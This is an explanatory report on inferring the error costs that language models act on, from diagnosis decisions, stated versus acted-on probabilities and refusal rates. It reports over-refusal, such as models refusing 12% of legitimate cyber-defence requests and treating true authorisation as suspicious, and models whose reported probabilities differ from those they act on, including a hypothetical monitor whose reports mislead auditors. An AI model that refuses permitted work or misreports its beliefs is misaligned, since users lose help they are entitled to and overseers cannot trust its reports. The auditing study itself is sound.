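The recovered cost ratios describe the models' behaviour much better than the models' stated ratios, except for Llama, where the difference is small. The stated ratios were usually higher than the ones the models' decisions implied. An auditor who only asked a model how it weighs false alarms against misses would therefore get a misleading answer.

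The models don't follow the costs they recommend. The researchers conclude that the models can't accurately describe the costs behind their decisions, but the prompt doesn't quite test that. They asked the models what the relative costs "should be" in a system for supporting clinical decisions, and a model that could accurately describe the costs behind its own decisions might still recommend different ones.

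The consistency scores for the recovered costs also need a baseline, because a score is informative only when it clearly exceeds the share of the model's most common decision. If a model defers on 95% of patients, the rule "always defer" scores 95% without weighing errors at all. Several of the recovered deferral ratios were close to zero, which the researchers attribute to models that almost always deferred. The highest score in any domain, 98.6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, probably reflects the same behaviour. The general costs this model proposed matched none of its diabetes decisions, as we would expect if it deferred on nearly everyone and its proposed costs never favoured deferring.

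In 3 of the 16 combinations of model and domain, however, the model's own general costs scored higher than the recovered ones. For Llama on fever, for instance, the scores were 64.0% and 60.1%. This can happen because the method maximises the likelihood of the decisions, not the number of matches. In the worked example, the fitted break-even probability of 0.254 agrees with only 7 of the 10 decisions, while a break-even probability of 0.15 agrees with 9. The likelihood penalises a large lapse more than a small one, so the fitted value moved towards patient G's probability and no longer matched the decisions for E and F. An auditor should calculate both the maximum-likelihood estimate and the estimate that matches the most decisions, and treat a large difference between them as a sign that a few odd decisions are driving the result.

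Random errors in the stated probabilities matter less than errors in one direction, which don't cancel out. Adding noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median recovered ratios under the basic prompt by at most 1% to 2.5%. Averaging five reports of each probability changed these medians by less than 2%. But if a model with a break-even probability of 0.15 consistently reported half the risk it acted on, its cost ratio would appear to be 12 instead of 5.7.

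### Putting a probability in the prompt

The researchers also repeated the decision prompt with a probability included. One version used the reference probability, calculated from the patient data or the clinicians' models. The other used the AI model's own estimate from the separate conversation.

Both versions made the models more decisive, so the recovered deferral ratios rose. Consistency rose as well. With the model's own probability in the prompt, the recovered costs explained 85.0% of Llama's decisions, 86.9% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 94.5% for DeepSeek and 100% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. (A score of 100% is the case in which the likelihood has no finite maximum, so a range of ratios fits equally well.)

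The second version is more revealing, because a model that already acts on a probability of 30% should not change its decisions when told that someone has estimated the probability at 30%. The decisions did change, so either the model had not been acting on that number, or being given a number changed how it treated deferral. The wording of the question may have contributed. A model given an estimate has less reason to say that it can't decide, and it can judge whether an illness is "likely" by comparing the estimate with one half.

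In either case, the recovered ratio depends on the prompt, as the criterion did in Laubrock's experiment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly finds, across the wider literature, that the results of revealed-preference tests on language models vary with the prompt, model, model version and domain. It recommends using these tests to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence that the system has a stable utility function.

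### Steering the recovered costs

If a recovered cost ratio differs from the intended one, the simplest remedy is to state the intended costs in the prompt. Yamin, Tang, Horvitz and Wilder tried this with several sets of costs and recovered the ratios again from the new decisions.

Progress was measured on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a ratio counts as much as halving it. Suppose a model's ratio is 2.5 under the basic prompt and the requested ratio is 10.

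| Ratio after the request | Progress towards the request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | −50% | Wrong direction |
| 5 | 50% | Undershoots |
| 7.6 to 13.2 | 80% to 120% | On target |
| 20 | 150% | Overshoots |

The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but by very uneven amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to reach the target, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to undershoot, Llama to overshoot, and DeepSeek to move the wrong way. Even GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. These reversals were more common for the cost ratio than for the deferral ratio.

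Some of the reversals may be less serious than they sound, because progress is measured relative to the original gap. If a model starts at 9 when the request is 10 and then moves to 8, its progress is −112%, though few operators would care about the difference. The prompt could also have confused the models. It gives deferral a fixed loss, but defines the total loss as the misclassification loss plus the cost of any deferral, and still requires an answer from a model that defers. A model could take this to mean that deferring incurs both losses, in which case it should never defer.

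The researchers then asked whether the recovered costs could predict how much requesting a different cost ratio would reduce a model's loss. Suppose a model with a cost ratio of 1 sees a patient whose probability of illness is 30%, and the operator requests a ratio of 9. Without the request, the model would rule out the illness, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 under the operator's costs. If it followed the request, it would diagnose the illness, at an expected cost of 0.7. The predicted saving on this patient is therefore 2.0, and repeating this calculation for all patients gives the predicted reduction in loss.

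Predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56, so the prediction explained about a third of the variation. It seems to have fallen short mainly because the models adopted the requested costs imperfectly. Using the costs recovered from the new decisions instead of the requested ones raised the correlation to 0.91.

These two figures are different kinds of evidence. An operator could have calculated the first prediction before trying the new prompt. The second prediction uses costs fitted to the same decisions whose results it predicts, so a high correlation is much easier to achieve. That correlation supports the method by showing that the cost model can describe the request's effect, but it wouldn't help an operator predict that effect in advance.

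The effect of giving models better probabilities was harder to predict. The researchers calculated how much each model would gain if it used the reference probabilities and kept its costs the same, but this predicted gain had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual gain. The correlation rose to 0.75 when they allowed the costs to change as well. An operator who gives a model more accurate risk estimates may therefore unintentionally change how it trades off errors against deferral.

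### Can some set of costs fit any decisions?

A sceptic might say that recovering costs proves nothing, because some costs will fit whatever a model does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general result of this kind. Behaviour alone doesn't uniquely determine both what an agent wants and how it pursues it, and preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. In the worked example, the decisions for every patient except G fit a model that acts on its stated probabilities and has a cost ratio of 5.7, but they also fit a model that has a cost ratio of 1 and treats a stated 15% as if it were 50%. Adding more patients would not show which description is correct.

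A recovered cost ratio always depends on assumptions about how the model decides, and not every set of decisions satisfies them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study with the same models and domains, explains which ones do. If costs could vary from patient to patient without limit, any behaviour would be optimal, since we could say that the model preferred whatever it did for each patient. The study therefore lets costs depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Under this restriction, the chance of choosing an action better suited to ill patients must never fall as the stated probability of illness rises.

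If a model's costs are fixed, its choices should shift in one direction as its stated probability rises. The companion study took 200 cases in each domain, repeated each five times, and sorted the results into five groups by stated probability. In 9 of the 16 combinations of model and domain, the choices moved clearly in the right direction from group to group. In six, the data were also consistent with no movement between some groups. For Llama on fever, the choices moved the wrong way by more than sampling error could explain, so fixed costs can't explain those decisions if its stated probabilities are its beliefs.

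When deferral is an option, the logit model also predicts that a system's log-odds of diagnosing over deferring when it is certain a patient is ill should equal its log-odds of ruling out the illness over deferring when it is certain a patient is healthy. This is because the correct decision costs nothing in either case, while deferring costs C_D. If a system readily diagnoses obvious illness but still defers on obviously healthy patients, its behaviour contradicts the formula for any values of the costs.

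Economists have a similar test for spending. Suppose a shopper buys basket A when B would have cost less, and later buys B when A would have cost less. If the shopper always prefers having more, no stable preference between the two explains both purchases. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes the general condition, which Sydney Afriat proved necessary and sufficient for choices to fit some utility function. The paper suggests testing language models in the same way, by giving them a role, a set of prices and an income.

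Such a test is easy to pass, so the accuracy of the fit also matters. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), which fits utility functions to models' choices between gambles, argues that a function must predict a model's behaviour well before it is interpreted. The best check is to predict decisions that were not used in the fitting. The closest equivalent in the diagnosis study is the correlation of 0.56, which provides modest support. A stricter check would be to recover the costs from half of the patients and predict the decisions for the other half.

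Zhou and Ackerman ran a check of this kind on another type of choice in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). Seven language models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4% of the held-out ones on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. Utilities fitted to random or arbitrary choices could not have been this accurate, so the fitted utilities captured a regular pattern.

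But the pattern didn't extend to other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work was judged the best. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to make an effort, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognise it. Similarly, a cost ratio recovered from yes-or-no questions about patients may predict a model's further answers to such questions very well, but poorly predict which risks the model mentions in a discharge letter.

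## Are the probabilities a model reports the ones it acts on?

Stated probabilities give the right cost ratio only if the model acts on them. Suppose a monitor raises an alert whenever it treats misconduct as at least 60% likely, but reports 30% when asked about a case at that threshold. Its true ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, so it treats a false alarm as 1.5 times as bad as a miss. An auditor who relies on the reports would put the threshold at 30%, calculate a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, and wrongly conclude that the monitor treats misses as the worse error, because the reported probabilities are lower than the ones it acts on.

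### How errors in the reports change the ratio

The recovered ratio is 1 divided by the odds at which the model starts to act. A probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5, and 30% to odds of 0.43. The monitor's reported odds are therefore 3.5 times too low, which makes the recovered ratio 3.5 times too high, whatever the true ratio is.

Other distortions affect some ratios more than others. A model that hedges might halve its log-odds, so it reports 25% when it believes 10%. The recovered ratio is then the square root of the true one. If a model exaggerates by doubling its log-odds, the recovered ratio is the square of the true one.

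| Distortion in the reports | True ratio of 1 becomes | True ratio of 9 becomes | True ratio of 99 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds half as large | 2 | 18 | 198 |
| Odds twice as large | 0.5 | 4.5 | 49.5 |
| Log-odds halved (hedging) | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Log-odds doubled (exaggeration) | 1 | 81 | 9,801 |

Random noise does less damage. If a model reports probabilities that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, its switch from not acting to acting looks more gradual, but the midpoint stays roughly where it was. It stays exactly there if cases are spread evenly on both sides of the threshold. When most cases lie well below the threshold, noise also shifts the midpoint somewhat, because many cases with a fairly high report are low-risk cases whose probability the model overstated.

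Suppose a model acts when its belief reaches 20%, which implies a cost ratio of 4, and two-thirds of its cases have beliefs between about 1% and 18%. If noise typically turns a belief of 20% into a report between 13% and 29%, the midpoint moves to a report of 23% and the recovered ratio falls to 3.3. Noise three times as large would reduce the ratio to 0.8. Yamin and colleagues added much milder noise in the diagnosis study, and the ratios hardly changed.

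### Miscalibration and misreporting

A reported probability can be wrong in two ways. A model is miscalibrated if its belief is wrong about the world, for example if it treats a 30% risk as 10%. It misreports if its statement differs from its belief. A model can misreport without intending to deceive. Yamin and colleagues note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that fine-tuning may teach a model to state distorted probabilities.

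A cost ratio inferred from a model's reported probabilities is biased only if those reports differ from the probabilities the model acts on. The model in the table starts to act when it believes the probability is 10%, so its true cost ratio is 9, meaning it treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

| Situation at the threshold | True risk | Belief | Report | Ratio from reports | Ratio from true risks |
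|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief, accurate report | 10% | 10% | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| Miscalibration only | 30% | 10% | 10% | 9 | 2.3 |
| Misreporting only | 10% | 10% | 30% | 2.3 | 9 |
| Both | 30% | 10% | 30% | 2.3 | 2.3 |

In the last row, the reports match the true risks perfectly but give the wrong ratio because the model doesn't act on them. So good calibration is no evidence that a model believes what it reports, and an auditor shouldn't correct the reports to match real frequencies before estimating the ratio. In the second row, that correction would change the estimate from 9, the right answer, to 2.3.

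### Do the reports contain everything the decisions reveal?

An auditor can't observe a belief directly, but she can check whether the reports account for the decisions. The main test that Yamin and colleagues propose is that once we know a model's belief, its decision should tell us nothing more about the outcome. In symbols,

P(ill | report, decision) = P(ill | report).

Suppose a model reports a 30% risk for each of 200 patients, then diagnoses the illness in 100 of them and rules it out in the other 100. If 50 patients in the first group and 10 in the second are ill, the reports are calibrated, because 60 in 200 is 30%. But the model evidently distinguished the two groups using information that its reports left out. If it acted on probabilities of 50% and 10%, the ratio of its cost for a miss to its cost for a false alarm could be anything from 1 to 9. An auditor who assumed that it acted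 on the reported 30% would see it diagnose half the patients at that risk and infer a ratio of about 2.3.

A miscalibrated report can pass the test. If 60 patients in each group had been ill, the report of 30% would be far too low, but the decisions would add no information about who was ill. The auditor also doesn't need to know the model's costs or assume that it decides perfectly, because the condition holds for any decision maker whose chance of choosing each option depends on the patient only through its belief, as in the logit model.

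The study's assumption that costs don't vary between patients could make the test misleading in medicine. A model might consider missed heart disease worse in older patients and so diagnose it more readily in them. Because older patients are also ill more often, the model's decisions would carry information about illness beyond its reported probabilities, even if those probabilities exactly matched its beliefs.

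None of the 16 combinations of model and domain passed a strict version of the test, which checks for any dependence between decision and illness that remains after accounting for the report. To measure how badly they failed, the researchers trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, to predict illness from the report alone and then from the report and the decision together. Adding the decision clearly reduced the error in 8 of the 16 combinations.

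They also asked for a probability again, telling the model that it would be scored by squared error, which rewards stating one's true belief. The table gives averages over the four domains.

| Model | Reduction in prediction error from adding the decision | Typical variation between repeated reports | Typical change under the scoring prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9 points | 7 points |
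| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 9 points | 9 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 11 points | 11 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 10 points | 22 points |

For the first three models, the reported probabilities left out little, and the scoring prompt changed them no more than asking again did. Llama's left out more and depended heavily on the wording. The standard prompt also did better on these tests than prompts that stated the costs of errors.

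The results depended on the domain as much as on the model. On heart disease, the decisions of all four models clearly added information, reducing error by an average of 16.3%. On diabetes, the reduction was close to zero for every model except Llama, where it was about 30%. But a reduction near zero is weak evidence that a model acts on the probabilities it reports if its decisions hardly vary, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning seems to have deferred on almost every diabetes patient.

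Recalibrating the reports didn't help. All 16 combinations still failed after isotonic regression, which adjusts probabilities to match real frequencies while keeping their order. This makes sense because the adjustment can't separate two patients who received the same report. But it can give the same value to patients with different reports, which discards information and may explain why most of the failures grew.

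A separate check tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. The probability of heart disease should equal the average of its probabilities with and without some further finding, weighted by how likely that finding is. All the models violated this rule, typically by much more than a statistical baseline did. The models whose reports best matched their decisions weren't necessarily the most coherent, so a model can act on the probabilities it reports even when they are incoherent.

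The framework's other test is whether choices move in the right direction as the stated probability rises, and as reported earlier, they usually did. If a model passes both tests, some nearly rational decision maker with the reported beliefs would behave as it does, but this doesn't show that the model holds those beliefs.

This gap is serious for cost ratios. The monitor whose reported odds are always 3.5 times too low would pass both tests, but its recovered ratio would be 3.5 times too high. It would pass one test because cases with the same report also have the same belief, so its decisions add no information beyond the reports. It would pass the other because its reports rise whenever its beliefs do, so its choices move in the right direction.

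### Combining several signs of belief

A model's belief could be inferred from the confidence it states or from confidence calculated from the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers at Google DeepMind found that each measure helped predict when models abstained from a question, even after allowing for the other. This was true of stated confidence even though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal activations held a richer signal than either measure, so neither alone is likely to capture the whole belief.

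The choice of confidence measure can greatly change the implied cost ratio. Under a prompt that urged caution, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, which implies that a wrong answer was about 3.3 times as costly as an unnecessary abstention. But the researchers had first divided the model's raw log-probabilities by 4.1 so that its confidence would match its accuracy. If the three rejected answers were equally likely, the same threshold on the raw scale would be about 99.98%, which would make a wrong answer more than 4,000 times as costly.

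Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat belief as a hidden quantity that every answer reflects imperfectly. They put 16 questions about each case to a model and look for a single number, z, that explains all the answers. For each yes-or-no decision, their formula is

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z.

Here β measures how strongly the model's decision depends on the belief, and α measures its tendency to act. The model is equally likely to act or not act when the log-odds of z are −α/β, so the cost ratio is e^(α/β). For example, if α is 4.4 and β is 2, the ratio is about 9 and the break-even probability is 10%. Each type of decision has its own α and β, but all the answers about a case have the same z.

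Three of the 16 questions asked for a probability (as a number, a range or a verbal rating), and the other 13 asked for a decision. One of the decision questions gave no costs, while the other 12 specified a probability threshold, a cost ratio or the payoffs of a bet. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on these questions in three domains, with 500 cases per domain. The models decided whether to screen patients for kidney disease, judged whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and predicted the results of social science experiments.

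To test the approach, Smolin and Wilder estimated z in new cases from the probability answers alone and used it to predict the decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions alone and used it to predict the probability answers. For highly capable models, the predictions of decisions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and the predictions of probability answers explained 60% to 90% of the variation in those answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, made almost no difference.

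For the best models, a single numerical report had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. This helps an auditor who can ask only once, at least if the system is strong.

But combining answers mainly reduces noise. It doesn't correct consistent misreporting, because Smolin and Wilder take the scale of z from the reports, assuming that a model's numerical report equals z on average. If a model's reported odds are always 3.5 times too low, the estimated z will also be too low, and the cost ratio will be wrong by the same factor as before.

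The decisions with stated thresholds offer a partial check. A model that follows instructions and acts on the probabilities it reports should switch at a z of 10% when told to act at 10%. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models with plotted thresholds, came closest to doing this. The weaker models' switching points also depended on the framing. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms. Consistent misreporting alone can't explain this difference, because it would have moved the switching point by the same amount in every framing.

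Even GPT-5.6 Terra's result doesn't show how a model decides when no one states a threshold. The prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, so a model could write down a probability, compare it with the stated threshold and follow the rule. When the costs are unstated, it may never produce a probability.

Reasoning also makes it harder to tell which belief a reported probability measures. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A probability given in a separate conversation may therefore be based on different reasoning than the decision. Asking for both in the same conversation would avoid this, but the model might adjust its decision to fit the probability it had just given.

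### When a model doesn't act on what it reports

Sometimes a model reports a fact correctly and then acts as if it were false. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a simple maze. The researchers used small classifiers that read the model's internal activations to estimate its beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and they inferred from its moves how much it valued each position.

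The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move, given the decoded belief, minus the expected value of the move the model made. If the best move was up, worth 2, and the model moved right, worth 1.5, the gap is 0.5. Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the classifiers decoded its position less accurately after reasoning, with exact accuracy in unfamiliar situations falling from 34.8% to 13.1%, so the smaller gap doesn't seem to come from more accurate beliefs about the maze.

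These figures depend on a weak estimate of the model's values. In unfamiliar situations, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in the estimated values rather than from moves that conflicted with the model's beliefs.

Okcu and colleagues asked the model in 15 situations whether each neighbouring cell was a wall. The model was right every time, while the classifiers were right in 73% to 100% of cases, depending on the direction and on whether the model had reasoned. But in three other situations, the model walked into a wall that it had correctly reported. The model gave its reports in separate runs, so it may have based them on information that it hadn't used when it moved.

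*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in question answering. Models kept answering when wrong answers carried heavy penalties, and lost far more than they would have by using their own stated confidence to decide when to abstain.

If an auditor treats a model's reported probabilities as its beliefs, any mismatch between those reports and the model's actions has to be explained by costs. A chatbot that reports a 90% chance of harm and answers anyway will seem to put very little weight on misses, even if its decision ignored the risk. Mismatches can also appear over time. In the decisions that Okcu and colleagues examined, gpt-oss-20b's preferred direction changed 682 times as it reasoned about its next move through a maze, but the accuracy of its reports about the maze changed on only 14 of those occasions. If a monitor switched between alerting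 and not alerting while its reported probabilities stayed the same, the auditor would infer a different cost ratio after each switch.

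## What do refusals reveal about the costs a language model acts on?

When a chatbot decides whether to refuse a request, a miss is an answer to a harmful request and a false alarm is a refusal of a harmless one. The two errors usually hurt different people. A needless refusal leaves a nurse without a dosage or a programmer without a fix, while a harmful answer may injure someone who has never used the chatbot. We need tests that measure both errors to see how a model trades one against the other.

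Early refusal tests measured only misses. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, added 250 safe requests that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, focuses on over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues also found that system prompts written for safety can increase refusals of both safe and unsafe requests. It is unclear whether such prompts make a model better at distinguishing the two or only more likely to refuse.

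### What system prompts change

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions an operator writes before any user arrives. The prompts fell into eight families, each with its own priority: answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, clarifying unclear ones, relying on evidence, obeying higher-ranking instructions, distrusting quoted text, offering safe alternatives, or treating harmful text as material to analyse. Each family had three levels of clarity. In the refusal family, the vague prompts contain only a general instruction to be safety-first, the explicit ones specify which requests to refuse, and the clearest ones also include instructions for doubtful cases. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts.

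The prompts changed the models' willingness to refuse (the criterion, c) much more than their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (d′). Prompt family had a partial eta squared of 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′, where partial eta squared is the share of variation a factor explains after the effects of the other factors are removed. All 13 models refused more readily under "refuse" prompts than under "answer" prompts, but d′ rose in some models and fell in others.

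The difference in c moves the hit rate and the false-alarm rate more than the difference in d′ does, although the raw differences look more alike. Mean c ranged from 0.302 under "refuse" prompts to 0.553 under "answer" prompts, and this gap of 0.25 moves both rates by the same amount on the z scale. Mean d′ ranged from 2.25 to 2.46, but this gap of 0.21 is split evenly between the two rates, so each moves by only about 0.1.

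Clearer instructions also made models refuse more without making them more accurate. Mean c fell from 0.506 under vague prompts to 0.435 under explicit ones and 0.363 under those with a fallback rule, while the differences in mean d′ (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41) were not statistically significant. Naming refusal as an option could also have caused some of the extra refusals. The vague "answer" prompts don't mention refusing, but the versions with a fallback include an instruction to refuse clearly harmful requests, and several other prompt families follow the same pattern.

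The choice of model affected d′ far more than the choice of prompt did. On the same 850 requests, d′ ranged from 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to 3.02 for Gemma-4-31B. An operator who wants fewer errors of both kinds would therefore gain more from a better model than from rewriting the prompt, which mostly trades one kind of error for the other.

We can express that exchange as a cost ratio. In the table, we assume that 1% of requests are harmful and that d′ is 2.36 throughout. The table is only an illustration, because we treat averages over 13 models as if they described one model.

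| System prompts | Mean c | Beta | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuse" family | 0.302 | 2.04 | 49 |
| "Answer" family | 0.553 | 3.69 | 27 |
| Vague, all families | 0.506 | 3.30 | 30 |
| Explicit, all families | 0.435 | 2.79 | 35 |
| Explicit with fallback, all families | 0.363 | 2.36 | 42 |

Switching from "answer" prompts to "refuse" prompts multiplies the implied ratio by about 1.8. In a stream of 10,000 requests, the switch would make this average model refuse 7 or 8 more of the 100 harmful ones and about 270 more of the 9,900 harmless ones. An operator who prefers the "refuse" prompt therefore accepts roughly 36 extra false alarms for each miss prevented.

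The factor of 1.8 is more trustworthy than the ratios themselves because it doesn't depend on the base rate. The test set was 71% harmful, and at that base rate the same two criteria imply ratios of 0.20 and 0.11, so the model would seem to treat false alarms as the worse error. But the factor does depend on d′. The same shift in c would multiply the ratio by 1.3 if d′ were 1 and by 2.7 if it were 4.

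The results for the three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) are much weaker evidence. Only 8 of the 28 requests that all 13 models answered were unsafe, so a different response to one unsafe request changes a model's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. When Gupta and Tanwisuth analysed every model on only those 28 requests, prompt family still affected c more than it affected d′, but the values of d′ changed.

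The labels are also imperfect. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified each response three times without seeing the request, and a panel of automated judges settled most of the disagreements between the three attempts. The final labels matched a human rater's for 72 of 105 responses, including 18 of 21 refusals but only 5 of 27 answers that withheld something dangerous and offered a safe alternative.

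### Refusing cyber defenders

A single ratio for all topics could hide large differences between them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the requests served a legitimate defence, so every refusal was a false alarm. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

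| Task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models' refusals in cybersecurity could come from a higher cost on misses or from poorer discrimination. Suppose a model has a beta of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 12.2% on ordinary requests, which gives a d′ of 2.33. Its false-alarm rate on malware analysis could rise to 34.3% because it puts a higher cost on misses, which lowers beta, or because it is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which lowers d′.

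| Explanation | d′ | c | Change in implied cost ratio | Hit rate on harmful malware requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer discrimination, same beta | 0.81 | 0 | None | 66% |
| Same discrimination, lower line | 2.33 | −0.76 | 5.9 times higher | 97% |

(To infer the change in the ratio, we assume that harmful requests are equally common in both kinds of work.) The hit rate would show which explanation is right, but we can't calculate it because the competition data contain no harmful requests.

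Some indirect evidence points to poor discrimination. Attackers and defenders often ask the same question in the same words, such as how a piece of malware survives a restart, and no model can tell identical messages apart without further context. The models refused 30.5% of requests with words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But the refusals depended on more than these words. A classifier that used numerical summaries of each request's meaning predicted refusals with an area under the ROC curve of 0.827, compared with 0.572 for one that used only the attack words and claims of authorisation. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models refuse whatever resembles harmful content. This would make d′ low for defensive work, although a model with a lower threshold for refusing anything on the subject would also refuse requests that resemble each other.

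The effect of authorisation is harder to explain by costs. When students mentioned that they were defenders or were taking part in a competition, the refusal rate was 21.8%, compared with 11.6% otherwise. With both attack words and such a claim, it reached 50%. A claim of authorisation doesn't make a miss any worse, so it should affect refusals only by changing the probability of harm. The claims in this competition were true, so the models treated evidence of innocence as a sign of harmful intent. They may have learned this from jailbreaks, in which attackers often pose as security researchers. If so, the extra refusals come from a higher estimated probability of harm, and an auditor who attributed them to costs would overestimate the cost ratio.

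The researchers also removed the claims from refused requests and resubmitted them, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of this drop may have nothing to do with the claims, because models that sample their answers will accept some refused requests on a second attempt even if the wording stays the same.

Some of the recorded refusals weren't refusals. The researchers detected them by searching for set phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might well contain. In a check of 200 responses, the search marked 50% as refusals and human judges marked 35%. The two agreed on 80% of the responses, so the search must have wrongly marked 35 of the 100 it flagged and missed 5 refusals among the other 100.

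If those error rates held everywhere, the overall refusal rate would still be about 12%, because the mistakes would cancel out. But the rate for system hardening would fall from 43.8% to about 31%, and the rate for log analysis would rise from 0% to 5%. So the differences between tasks are probably real but smaller than they look.

In tests of cyber requests to Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A lower line for refusal would produce both changes, which suggests a higher cost ratio. d′ may also have changed, but we would need the actual rates to tell.

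### How well models predict their own refusals

If a model can predict what it will refuse, an auditor might be able to learn its threshold for refusing by asking it. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* tested four models on 300 requests, each in three wordings. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Each model predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. A hit here is a correctly predicted refusal, so d′ measures how well a model predicts its own refusals, not how well it recognises harm.

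| Model | d′ for predicting refusals | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |

Llama's predictions separated the requests it would refuse from those it would answer about as well as Claude's did, but it predicted far too many refusals. Even for requests that it almost always answered, it wrongly predicted a refusal about 31% of the time. Sonnet 4 also predicted too many, with 60 predicted refusals that didn't happen and only 3 refusals that it failed to predict. An auditor who used these predictions instead of the models' actual decisions would set both models' refusal thresholds too low and overestimate their cost ratios.

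The predictions are also least accurate on the requests where an auditor most needs them, those that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. A model's accuracy on these requests was between 56% and 79%. They are probably the requests closest to the boundary between what the model answers and what it refuses. GPT-5.2 had 75 such requests and Llama had 18.

The paper found almost no requests that a model refused 40% to 60% of the time, and interprets this as a sharp transition from answering to refusing. But each request was tested with only one response to each of three wordings, so its refusal rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and almost no request could fall in that range. Measuring how sharp the transition is would take many more responses to each request.

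### What system cards can support

AI companies publish some refusal rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives rates for both errors across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The "harmless response" rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answered without helping with the harm. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that the model declined.

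| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Over-refusals, no system prompt | Harmless responses, Claude.ai | Over-refusals, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |

On Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, a system prompt with safety instructions raises both rates for all four models. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar pattern. If we treat the two rates as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, Opus 5 has a d′ of 4.9 without the prompt and 4.8 with it, so its ability hardly changes. But at a base rate of 1%, its implied cost ratio rises from about 4 to 37, and Sonnet 5's rises from 22 to 175.

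These levels are much less reliable than the direction of the change. Fable 5's over-refusal rate without a system prompt is 0.01%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. A rate of 0.01% implies a cost ratio of 0.6, while 0.02% implies 1.1, so the test isn't precise enough to establish which error the model treats as worse. Fable 5.1's observed rate of 0% gives no finite ratio.

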